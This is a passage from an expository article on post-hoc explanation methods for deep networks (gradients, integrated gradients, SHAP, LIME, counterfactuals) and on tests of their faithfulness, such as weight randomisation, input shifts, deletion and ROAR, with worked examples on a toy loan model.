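# Explanations of deep networks: why they are unstable, and what they can show about fairness, privacy and robustness

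## What an explanation of a deep network is, and what it is expected to show

A deep neural network is a function fitted to data. It takes in a list of numbers (the pixels of a photograph, the fields of a loan application), passes them through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, and outputs a score, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog or that the applicant will repay. Training sets the weights, of which a large network has millions or billions. Nobody can look at them and say why a particular applicant scored 0.4.

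A post-hoc explanation method is a separate procedure that takes a trained network and one of its outputs and produces an account meant to explain that output. The account may be a heat map laid over a photograph, a ranked list of the fields that counted against a loan applicant, or a statement that the same applicant would have got the loan with a somewhat higher income. The network's prediction does not depend on this account. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, needs no separate explanation because a person can follow its computation line by line.

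Engineers use post-hoc explanations to find bugs, and scientists use them to get ideas about their data. A more demanding use is as evidence that a model is fair, works reliably on unfamiliar inputs, or protects personal data. Whether an explanation can provide such evidence depends a good deal on exactly what it computes.

### How the main methods work

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) represents a network as a function f that maps n real numbers to a score between 0 and 1. If the network sorts inputs into several classes, f gives the score for one class. An attribution for the input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is a list of n numbers, where the i-th number represents the contribution of xᵢ to f(x). Most methods measure that contribution against a baseline b, an input that represents the absence of information. For image networks, the baseline is often a black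 image. A saliency map is an attribution over pixels, shown as a picture.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ at x, which is the rate at which the score changes with a tiny change in feature i. One backward pass through the network computes it for every feature. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the feature's value to give xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. This is done by analogy with linear models, where coefficient times value is exactly what a feature adds to the score. In a deep network the product is only an estimate, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order approximation of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero.

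Occlusion skips the calculus. It replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, by its baseline value, runs the network again and records the drop:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to bᵢ)

Each feature costs a full run of the network.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

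The scores sum to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 calls to the network are enough to approximate the integral.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the score when the network has only the features in the set S to go on. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

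where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words: line the features up in a random order, add them one at a time, note how much the score rises when feature i arrives, and average over all orders. An exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ subsets, so practical tools sample. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this idea. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that match the output exactly, give nothing to missing features, and never fall when a change to the model makes a feature count for more. The proof takes v as given, though, and that hides a choice. Most networks cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide what goes in its place. SHAP's definition uses the average output over data that agree with x on the features in S, and its estimators often simplify this by treating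 the features as independent.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small readable model around the input. It first recodes the input as on/off switches, one per word or per patch of similar pixels. Then it switches random subsets off, runs the network on each altered input, and fits a linear model g with few non-zero weights to the results. Formally it minimises

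L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L is the squared error between f and g, with each altered input z counting in proportion to its closeness πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), and Ω is a penalty on complexity. The weights of g are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee later showed that one particular closeness function makes this regression return Shapley values; LIME's own does not. Ribeiro and colleagues were open about the limits. No on/off pattern of patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, and where f bends sharply even close to x, there may be no faithful linear g to find.

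Counterfactual explanations give no scores at all. A counterfactual is a nearby input that gets a different decision:

the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

A difference that the person could bring about, such as paying off a credit card, offers recourse. In *SoK*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) define the cost of recourse as the effort needed to make that change.

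### One function and several correct answers

A function small enough to work by hand shows how far these methods can part. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂)

where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The score rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, and then it stays at 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used this little network to argue for DeepLIFT, their own baseline-based attribution method. One can picture a lender that approves anyone with either a good salary or a guarantor, and an applicant who has both. The input is (1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), and the score goes from 0 to 1.

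At (1, 1) the sum is 2, inside the flat part, so both partial derivatives are 0, and so is gradient times input. Occlusion compares f(1, 1) = 1 with f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 0) = 1, so each feature again gets 0. For integrated gradients, the points on the line from the baseline are (α, α), where f = 1 − relu(1 − 2α). Each partial derivative is 1 while α is below 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 0.5 for each feature. For Shapley values, v is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set. The first feature added raises v by 1 and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

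| Method | Scores for x₁ and x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | Would a tiny change in this feature move the score from here? |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | Would the score drop if this feature alone went missing? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | How does the rise from the baseline divide if all features grow together? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | How much does this feature add, on average, when features arrive in random order? |

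The table's arithmetic is correct, and the applicant could lose the guarantor and still keep the loan. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the model ignores guarantors, because the guarantor decides the outcome for an applicant without a salary.

LIME's answer depends on the width σ. If the fit uses each of the four on/off combinations once, with straight-line distance, an intercept and no penalty on complexity, both features get 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)). This is about 0.47 for σ = 3, 0.27 for σ = 1 and 0.02 for σ = 0.5. The result is close to the Shapley answer when the neighbourhood is wide and to the occlusion answer when it is narrow. Counterfactuals similarly depend on how distance is measured. If the lender approves at a score of 0.5 or more, the nearest refusal by straight-line distance lies just below (0.25, 0.25). If distance is instead the total change summed over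 both features, points just below (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are just as near.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), the applicant with a salary and no guarantor, integrated gradients assigns 0 to both features because the score there is already 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a similar example, f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the same change of baseline turns scores of (0.5, 0.5) into (0, 1). They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

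Flat regions of this kind also occur in large networks, where explanation methods also disagree. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) looked for them in Inception, an image classifier, by gradually dimming 30 random photographs towards black. In the network's deepest layer, the activations stayed nearly the same as for the original image (a cosine distance below 0.01) at every brightness above 60% of the original.

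### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that are more demanding than correct arithmetic and that earlier papers often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A text generator trained on human-written reasons will produce plausible explanations of a classifier's decisions, but nothing guarantees that they match what the classifier does. Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

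People cannot judge by looking whether an explanation matches the model, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help much either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

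Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be faithful everywhere, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. They hold inherently interpretable models to the same standard, because their interpretability is also only a claim until someone tests it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

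An explanation should also be stable, meaning that it barely changes when the input barely changes and the output stays the same. Sarpong and Commey give a strict version, which requires one fixed number L such that ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y, where φ is the attribution. Robustness concerns predictions rather than explanations, and either property can hold without the other. In the worked example, moving the input from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.50, 0.51) changes the score only from 0.99 to 1, but changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (0, 0). A linear score with very large weights has the same gradient everywhere, so its explanation is perfectly stable, yet a slight change to the input can flip the decision.

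Some researchers treat instability as proof of unfaithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to the assumption that a model which gives similar outputs on similar inputs must have reasoned similarly. The worked example counts against that inference. Both gradients are exactly correct, and they differ because the function has a kink between the two points. An explanation can be faithful, at least in the narrow sense of correctly describing the function at a point, and still be useless at a nearby point.

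### Fairness, privacy and robustness

The most common technical definitions of fairness compare groups. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not unfairly depend. A group disparity is a difference between groups in outcomes or error rates. As Ferry and colleagues explain, statistical parity requires equal approval rates, equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who merit approval, and equalized odds also requires equal refusal rates among those who do not. Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) count more than 21 formulas for fairness and point out that the main families cannot all be satisfied at once, except by perfect or trivial classifiers.

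Privacy concerns what outsiders can learn about people from a model or from what it releases. Membership inference works out whether a given record was in the training data, model inversion reconstructs private inputs or training data, and model extraction builds a copy of the model from its outputs. Differential privacy limits the leak by requiring that, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, the probability of any released result differs by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Datta and colleagues object that differential privacy doesn't cover how personal data is collected or used.

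Robustness is how well a model's predictions hold up when the input changes. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) lists adversarial attacks, noise, and shifts between the training data and the data in use as examples of such changes. For small adversarial changes, robustness has a precise definition: the decision at x is robust within radius r if it stays the same for every x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r. Shifts in the data are harder to define, because nobody can list in advance how the world will differ.

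### The argument for checking a model by its explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) point out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that accuracy is easy to score, but that nobody can list every test a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every confounder that might make a credit score discriminatory. They call this problem incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty, which can be quantified. They argue that when the specification is incomplete, people can check whether the system's reasoning is sound if the system explains it.

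An explanation sometimes reveals a problem that accuracy on held-out data does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either topic. Once LIME had identified these words, a simple word count could confirm the problem. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class.

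Doshi-Velez and Kim claim less than their opening suggests. They argue that interpretability can help people judge properties such as fairness and privacy qualitatively, and they note that research on both has flourished using formal definitions, without needing explanations. They were also writing about interpretability in general. A deep network with a post-hoc explanation is a harder case, because the reasoning in the explanation is not the computation that produced the output. The argument needs four premises in this case.

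1. The explanation is faithful. Otherwise people are checking reasoning that the model did not use.
2. The explanation is stable. An auditor sees explanations for a handful of inputs and has to assume that much the same would hold for their neighbours.
3. A person can read the property in question off the explanation.
4. Releasing the explanation does no harm.

Even a perfect explanation of a network may not show whether it is fair, private or robust. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that knowing exactly how a model handles harmless-looking variables does not certify its fairness, because those variables can carry information about the protected one, and that privacy faces the same problem. An attribution also describes only one decision, whereas a group disparity is a fact about all the decisions together, robustness concerns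 every input within some distance of a given one, and differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that detecting bias may require understanding the model's general patterns, while justifying a single decision requires knowing the reasons for that decision.

Datta and colleagues note that explanations can do harm because they inherently reveal information, and cite work in which attackers used them to infer whether particular records were in the training data and to build close copies of models. A company may have to take that risk if the law requires it to explain its decisions. Researchers remain divided on the argument as a whole. Binkyte and colleagues give explainability aiding fairness as an example of two goals that support each other, while Datta and colleagues say that post-hoc explainers should help diagnose unfairness but often do not.

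What an explanation must show depends on its use. Doshi-Velez and Kim advise researchers to match the evaluation to the claim. The same advice suits anyone deciding whether to rely on an explanation, who should first settle what claim it must support, for whom, and against what failure. A developer looking for a spurious cue needs only a lead and can tolerate many false ones, because each will be tested. A rejected loan applicant needs to know of a change that would actually reverse the decision. An auditor certifying that a lender does not discriminate needs a claim about all applicants, may have to get it from a lender with reasons to hide the answer, and could easily be misled by an explanation good enough for the developer.

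## Testing whether an explanation reflects what the model computes

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, so researchers test it indirectly. They change something whose effect on a faithful explanation they can predict, such as the network's weights, the coding of its inputs or the features it receives, and check whether the explanation behaves as predicted. Each test catches some kinds of unfaithful explanation and misses others. Changing the weights is a sensible first test because it requires no new training and can quickly rule out a method.

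### Randomising the weights and the labels

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers destroys what it learned from its data, so an explanation that described the trained network should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The tester computes a saliency map, then randomises the weights one layer after another, starting from the output layer, and recomputes the map after each step until the whole network is random. A variant randomises each layer separately, keeping the trained weights in the others. At each stage the tester compares the new map with the original, using the rank correlation between pixel scores or SSIM, a measure of how alike two images are patch by patch.

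Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on an Inception network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of clothing. Plain gradients changed a great deal, as did GradCAM, a coarser map that weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradient values to zero whenever the backward pass crosses a relu, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. It hardly changed on any network or dataset. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps together, also hardly changed.

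Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the bird in a photograph after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But when the scores kept their signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input or by its difference from the baseline. If the input is a digit on a black background, the pixels outside the strokes are 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are, and the digit stays visible.

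In a companion test, the tester shuffles the training labels, trains a second network until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of the properly trained network. If a heat map of a CT scan stays the same after the network is retrained on shuffled diagnoses, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses. Adebayo and colleagues trained these networks to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels, but they did no better than guessing on new data. Gradients and GradCAM maps again changed. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence. The integrated-gradients maps changed mainly in sign, and an analyst going by appearance could have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

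An edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model, produces pictures very similar to the maps that failed. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) attributes the failure to modified backpropagation rules, finding that only methods that use them can produce maps that converge on the same pattern regardless of the later layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favorably, as showing what information from the input the network used rather than scoring the inputs.

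The weight test faces two serious objections. One is that the right map may be the same for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. An untrained network that responds to the digit and a trained network that recognises it should both produce a map of the digit, so similar maps are not evidence against the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learned and which images the tester uses. To address this, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in a random half of the images and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. Guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks, even on whole digits.

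Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test as a ranking. Noise gets the best marks. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the same patch of the map before and after randomisation, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two variances, and C is a small constant. Random speckle has zero covariance, so its similarity is close to the minimum, which counts as a perfect pass. Gradients in deep relu networks look a lot like noise, and this may account for some of their success.

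Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the top layers preserves part of the computation. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no set of weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank both before and after randomisation. Strongly active channels also tend to keep dominating. When one group of channels is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, and its contribution to a neuron is positive, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of matching that contribution under random weights. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy activations forward past a layer's weights. In one such network, a ResNet-34, randomising a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful explanation should also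 have stayed similar.

Despite these objections, the test is still useful as a yes-or-no check. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to changes in the model, but not that a bigger response means a better explanation. Yona and Greenfeld also accept the principle, but suspect the check is too easy to pass to help in choosing between methods. A failure still matters to an auditor, whichever of the reasons caused it, because a map that is the same for the trained and untrained networks cannot show what the model learned in training, even if it is correct for both.

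### Adding a constant to every input

Another quick check leaves the computation alone and changes only how the inputs are written down. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant vector m to every input and adjust the first layer to cancel it. A neuron there computes z = wᵀx + b. If its new bias is b − wᵀm, then on the shifted input it computes

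wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

which is what it computed before. Every later layer receives the same numbers, and the outputs and gradients are identical. An explanation of the model should therefore be identical too.

The lender from the worked example, with its score 1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂), shows how gradient times input can depend on where the input scale starts. An applicant at (0.5, 0.25) scores 0.75, the gradient is (1, 1), and gradient times input gives (0.5, 0.25), so salary appears to count for twice as much as the guarantor. If the lender records both fields on a scale that starts at −1 instead of 0, the same applicant is at (−0.5, −0.75) and still scores 0.75, but gradient times input gives (−0.5, −0.75). Both features now seem to count against the applicant, and the guarantor seems to matter more.

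Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. Gradients and guided backpropagation passed. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) failed. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each neuron among that neuron's inputs. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was a black image, meaning the lowest pixel value in each version, but it failed again when m was a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift.

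Those results reflect the choice of baseline more than integrated gradients itself. If the baseline b shifts by the same m as the input x, (x + m) − (b + m) is still x − b, the gradients along the path are the same, and so are the scores. A baseline of zeros is a black image in one coding and a white image in the other, so the two explanations compare the digit with different images. Anyone who reports integrated gradients therefore has to state what the baseline means in the units of the data, and keep that meaning when the preprocessing changes.

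Someone could also exploit this weakness deliberately. Kindermans and colleagues chose m so that gradient times input would reproduce a hand-drawn cat, by solving (x + m) · ∂f/∂x = ŝ for m, pixel by pixel, where ŝ is the drawing. They limited the shift so that the digit stayed visible. The explanation for the digit's classification then showed a cat, and so did the explanations from integrated gradients and LRP. Anyone would notice a cat, but the equivalent in audio or a table of loan data might go unnoticed. Normalising the data first would cancel this particular shift, though Kindermans and colleagues warn that it might not cancel other transformations.

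A pass means little by itself. Guided backpropagation passes, and so would a method that returned the same picture for every input.

### Deleting the top-scored features

Unlike the two checks so far, the deletion test measures whether the highlighted features matter to the output. The tester sorts the features by score, replaces the top ones with a baseline value, runs the network again after each replacement and plots the output. If the explanation is right about what the model relies on, the output should fall fast. The insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the top features first.

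Deletion can reverse the ranking given by the weight test. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each photograph with patches from a blurred copy and averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This gap led them to examine the weight test.

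There are several deletion tests, and their results can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three common criteria that rank the same pair of explanations differently. Comprehensiveness measures how much removing the highlighted features lowers the output, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much keeping only those features lowers the output, so lower is better. Infidelity measures how badly the explanation's scores predict changes in the output when the input changes, so lower is better.

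The measures conflict in the lender example. Take the applicant with both a salary and a guarantor, whose score is 1, and an explanation that highlights only the salary. Removing the salary leaves the score at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst result possible here. Keeping only the salary also leaves the score at 1, so sufficiency is 0, which is perfect. For small changes to the input, the gradient's scores of (0, 0) do better on infidelity than the Shapley scores of (0.5, 0.5), because the output doesn't change. Each figure is correct but measures a different property, as the explanation methods themselves do, so reporting one of them simply as "faithfulness" hides which property was measured.

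*Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of attribution methods on deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to the replacement value. A method's rank can therefore change because the tester filled the gaps with noise instead of plausible background.

But the main objection to deletion is that a photograph full of grey holes resembles nothing in the training data. The output may fall because the picture is unfamiliar, not because it has lost information the network relied on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% on intact pictures to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information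 was therefore still there, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliarity of the pictures.

### Retraining after deletion

The same paper proposes a solution called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes an attribution for every picture in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-scoring fraction of pixels in each, trains a network from scratch on the altered pictures and records its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each fraction. They also included two controls that don't use the model, a random ranking and an edge filter.

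They first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which 4 carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features on top. When they deleted the top-ranked features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy correctly held until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to go.

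The usual methods did badly on photographs. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the networks retrained without the 90% of pixels that each method scored highest. Lower accuracy indicates a better method.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
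| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Removing the pixels that integrated gradients rated most important did less damage than removing pixels at random. VarGrad, which adds random noise to the picture several times and takes the variance of the resulting gradients, did far better than random selection. SmoothGrad, which averages the noisy gradients, did no better than random selection, but squaring the gradients before averaging brought its result close to VarGrad's.

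Common attribution methods did worse than random partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, which put pixels with large negative scores at the bottom of the list, as if they hardly mattered. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, so that only size counted, the basic methods did better than random, but only slightly.

A dataset with duplicated information shows a deeper problem. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 equally often, features x₁ and x₂ are exact copies of it, and x₃ is a coin toss. A model outputs x₁ and ignores the other two features, so the faithful explanation gives all the credit to x₁. A tester deletes one feature at a time by setting it to 0 and measures accuracy.

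| Feature deleted | Same model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, which the model uses | 50% | 100% |
| x₂, an unused copy | 100% | 100% |
| x₃, unused noise | 100% | 100% |

When x₁ is deleted, the retrained model learns to read x₂ instead, so its accuracy stays at 100%. The only correct explanation therefore gets the same score as one that names a coin toss. Deleting a second feature lowers the retrained model's accuracy to 50% if the ranking puts x₂ after x₁, but leaves it at 100% if the ranking puts x₃ there, although the original model ignored both x₂ and x₃. ROAR would thus give a higher score to an explanation that spreads credit over both copies, which is false of the model even though it describes the data well.

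Hooker and colleagues recognised that accuracy might not fall until every redundant copy had been deleted, so they recommend deleting at several levels and looking for a sudden drop. This can reveal redundancy in the data, but it does not show which copy the model used. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so it mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Photographs contain many near-copies because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and the 63.53% accuracy that remains after random deletion suggests how much redundancy there is.

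The example also shows why the problem is hard to avoid. To find out whether the model uses x₁ or x₂, a tester has to give them different values, but they are always equal in the training data. So any deletion that could identify the feature in use must create a kind of input that was absent from the training data.

In photographs, a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If an attribution follows the outline of a bird, the holes are shaped like a bird. Smooth, clumped maps also have an advantage, since a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but cannot recover a missing region. On the smaller pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy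 did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed when integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP selected them. GradCAM slightly outscored the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and they closed the gap by blurring their own maps, although blurring adds no information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same bias towards blurriness in both ROAR and a related test named ROAD. VarGrad's dramatic results may partly reflect this bias, because Hooker and colleagues observed that it tended to remove whole objects where other methods removed scattered pixels.

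Plain deletion with several replacement values has faults, but it is a more relevant test than ROAR for deciding whether a particular lender's model relies on a particular field. ROAR is better suited to finding where the information in a dataset lies. It also needs the training data and a lot of computing power, and an outside auditor is unlikely to have either.

### Planting a known answer

The tests so far don't compare explanations with a known correct answer. A tester can make such a comparison by designing a task that a model can solve only by using a chosen feature, training a network on it, and checking whether the explanation identifies that feature.

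Yona and Greenfeld tested explanation methods by training networks to do different tasks on the same pictures. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy. The correct map of a picture therefore depends on the network, so an edge detector, or any method that behaves like one, would fail the test. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object each time. In a harder version, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label from whichever picture belonged to a chosen group of five classes. Both methods highlighted both pictures when the network was untrained, but only the espresso after training.

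So guided backpropagation, which fails the weight test on ordinary photographs, does well when the correct explanation is known. The digits give stronger evidence than the photographs, because the network classified only about 77% of the photographs correctly. That is far above the 20% expected from guessing, but for many photographs we can't be sure the network used the intended half. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps only by looking at examples.

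*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) evaluates explanations numerically instead of by visual inspection. It constructs ground-truth explanations for simple images, time series and tables by intervening on the inputs, then measures how closely the distribution of importance in an explanation matches the one in the ground truth.

This kind of test can mislead when the network has found another way to solve the task. In the duplicated-feature example, a tester who had planted x₂ as the informative feature would mark the faithful explanation wrong. High accuracy proves that the model uses the planted feature only if nothing else in the data could produce that accuracy. Success on an artificial task also may not carry over to a real one. A method that can tell a circle from a digit can find one compact cue, but it may not be able to explain a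 loan decision that depends on twenty interacting fields. Planted answers are most useful when they imitate the failure the auditor is worried about. Whether explanations can find unplanted shortcuts in real models is a question about robustness.

### When methods disagree

A real model has no planted answer to check an explanation against, and people commonly run several methods and compare them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. By disagreement they meant that the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the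 refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores could not be compared between methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to hold the same position in both lists, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Two other measures compare how the explanations order any set of features the user cares about. The researchers applied all six measures to six explanation methods: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

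The amount of disagreement depended on the data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders, giving a negative rank correlation. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but it could not fall below 0.6, because it compared the top five of the seven features and any two sets of five share at least three. Two random rankings would average 0.71. Disagreement was worse on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and worse still on news articles, where most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.

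On photographs, explanation methods agreed far more when they scored patches of similar pixels than when they scored single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Disagreement alone does not show that any of the methods is wrong. Gradients and Shapley values disagreed about the lender's applicant, but both were correct because they measure different things. Agreement does not show that the methods are right, either. On the tabular data, gradient times input agreed consistently with integrated gradients, but both multiply gradients by the input or something close to it, so their agreement is little independent evidence. Because methods can disagree, a claim based on an explanation is incomplete until someone names the method and says why what it measures is relevant.

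Practitioners seldom have such a reason. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose SHAP in 67% of the conflicts in which it appeared and gradient times input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. About another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, which favors plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

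The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners either resolve disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve them. The percentage is very rough because it comes from the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal heuristics, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no method, and only two proposed measuring fidelity.

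*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds to disagreement between explanation methods by adding agreement between them to the training objective, so the developer can set how much the methods will disagree about the finished model. This changes the model, possibly into one that is easier to explain. It also removes disagreement as a warning sign. Explanations that agree because of this training still have to pass the tests above.

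### Which tests recent benchmarks keep

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have kept most of these tests despite the objections, often in a modified form. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists both weight randomisation and the constant shift among its metrics. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, uses a cheaper version of weight randomisation. It compares the trained network f with a single fully random one, f_R, and computes

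[ξ(Φ(x, f_R)) − ξ(Φ(x, f))] / ξ(Φ(x, f))

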